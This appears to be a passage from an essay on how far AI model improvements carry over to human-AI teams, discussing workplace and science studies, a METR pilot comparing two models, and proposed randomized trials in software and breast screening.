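In offices, people work with colleagues as well as with AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026, *Organization Science*) describes a preregistered field experiment on how AI affects performance, the sharing of expertise and the social side of working together. An AI-only benchmark score is relevant to performance, but it doesn't measure whether an engineer still asks a colleague in sales for advice.

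The standard of comparison also changes when people work with colleagues. If two people normally do a job together, as in Swedish breast screening, an employer wants to know whether one person with AI does as well as the pair. That person might do better with AI than alone but still do worse than the pair.

In scientific research, a stage of the work that AI doesn't speed up may limit the gains from using it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined data on the use of Google's Gemini with a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But they also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses.

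Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month but has the equipment to test only eight. With AI it thinks of fifteen, and with a better AI it might think of twenty, but it would still test eight. The carry-over rate, measured by hypotheses tested, is therefore zero, even though nobody has become careless or ignored good advice. The laboratory could still benefit if the AI helped it choose which eight to test.

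Checking AI output can also become a bottleneck. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists reported spending a lot of time on checking. They asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request called for more expertise. This suggests that they check selectively, but many of their checks would happen outside the chat, and the data don't show how many errors they missed.

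Codreanu and colleagues relied on scientists' reports of their own time, and the developers in METR's first trial were badly wrong about theirs. The survey of scientists didn't measure how well they work without AI or how well the AI works alone, so the seven hours reported in it can't show what a better model would add.

### What a field estimate would take

None of the workplace studies in the table measured all three scores.

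| Study | Machine alone | People alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 test of CAD (not a workplace) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gommers and colleagues | No | Yes, in pairs | Yes |
| METR's two trials with developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maier and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Codreanu and colleagues | No | No | Only reported time savings |

Estimating the carry-over rate requires two scores for AI alone and two for people working with AI, but no group of people working without it. This avoids the problem that spoiled METR's follow-up, where some developers refused to give up AI. Such developers may still accept an older model for a while.

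In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, but it compared the two models on equal terms.

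We could find out how much of the model's improvement reached its users by comparing that speed-up with the speed-up between the models working alone. If Fable 5 alone also needs 4.4 hours to do what Opus 4.6 alone does in eight, the teams sped up as much as the models did. If it needs only two hours, much of the improvement didn't reach users.

To extend this to ordinary work, a company could randomly give each developer the older or the newer model for a month and then swap them. Developers would have to list their tasks before learning which model they would get, so that they couldn't save the hard ones for the better model. Each model would also attempt a random sample of the same tasks alone, starting from the same version of the code. Reviewers who didn't know who had produced each result would judge whether it was usable. Developers working with a model could then be compared with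 the model alone on the same measure, such as the share of tasks finished acceptably within a day.

In breast screening, researchers could randomly assign women to an older or newer version of the same AI while keeping the rules for sorting mammograms fixed. They could later run both versions alone on every stored mammogram, at no risk to the women, and use cancer records to score both the AI versions and the teams. But few women have cancer, so if the newer version alone found 10 percentage points more of the cancers, a trial as large as the Swedish one would estimate the carry-over rate only to within about 0.5. Narrowing that to 0.2 would take about 390,000 women in each group. A national screening programme could collect data on that scale by introducing a software update at different clinics on randomly chosen dates.
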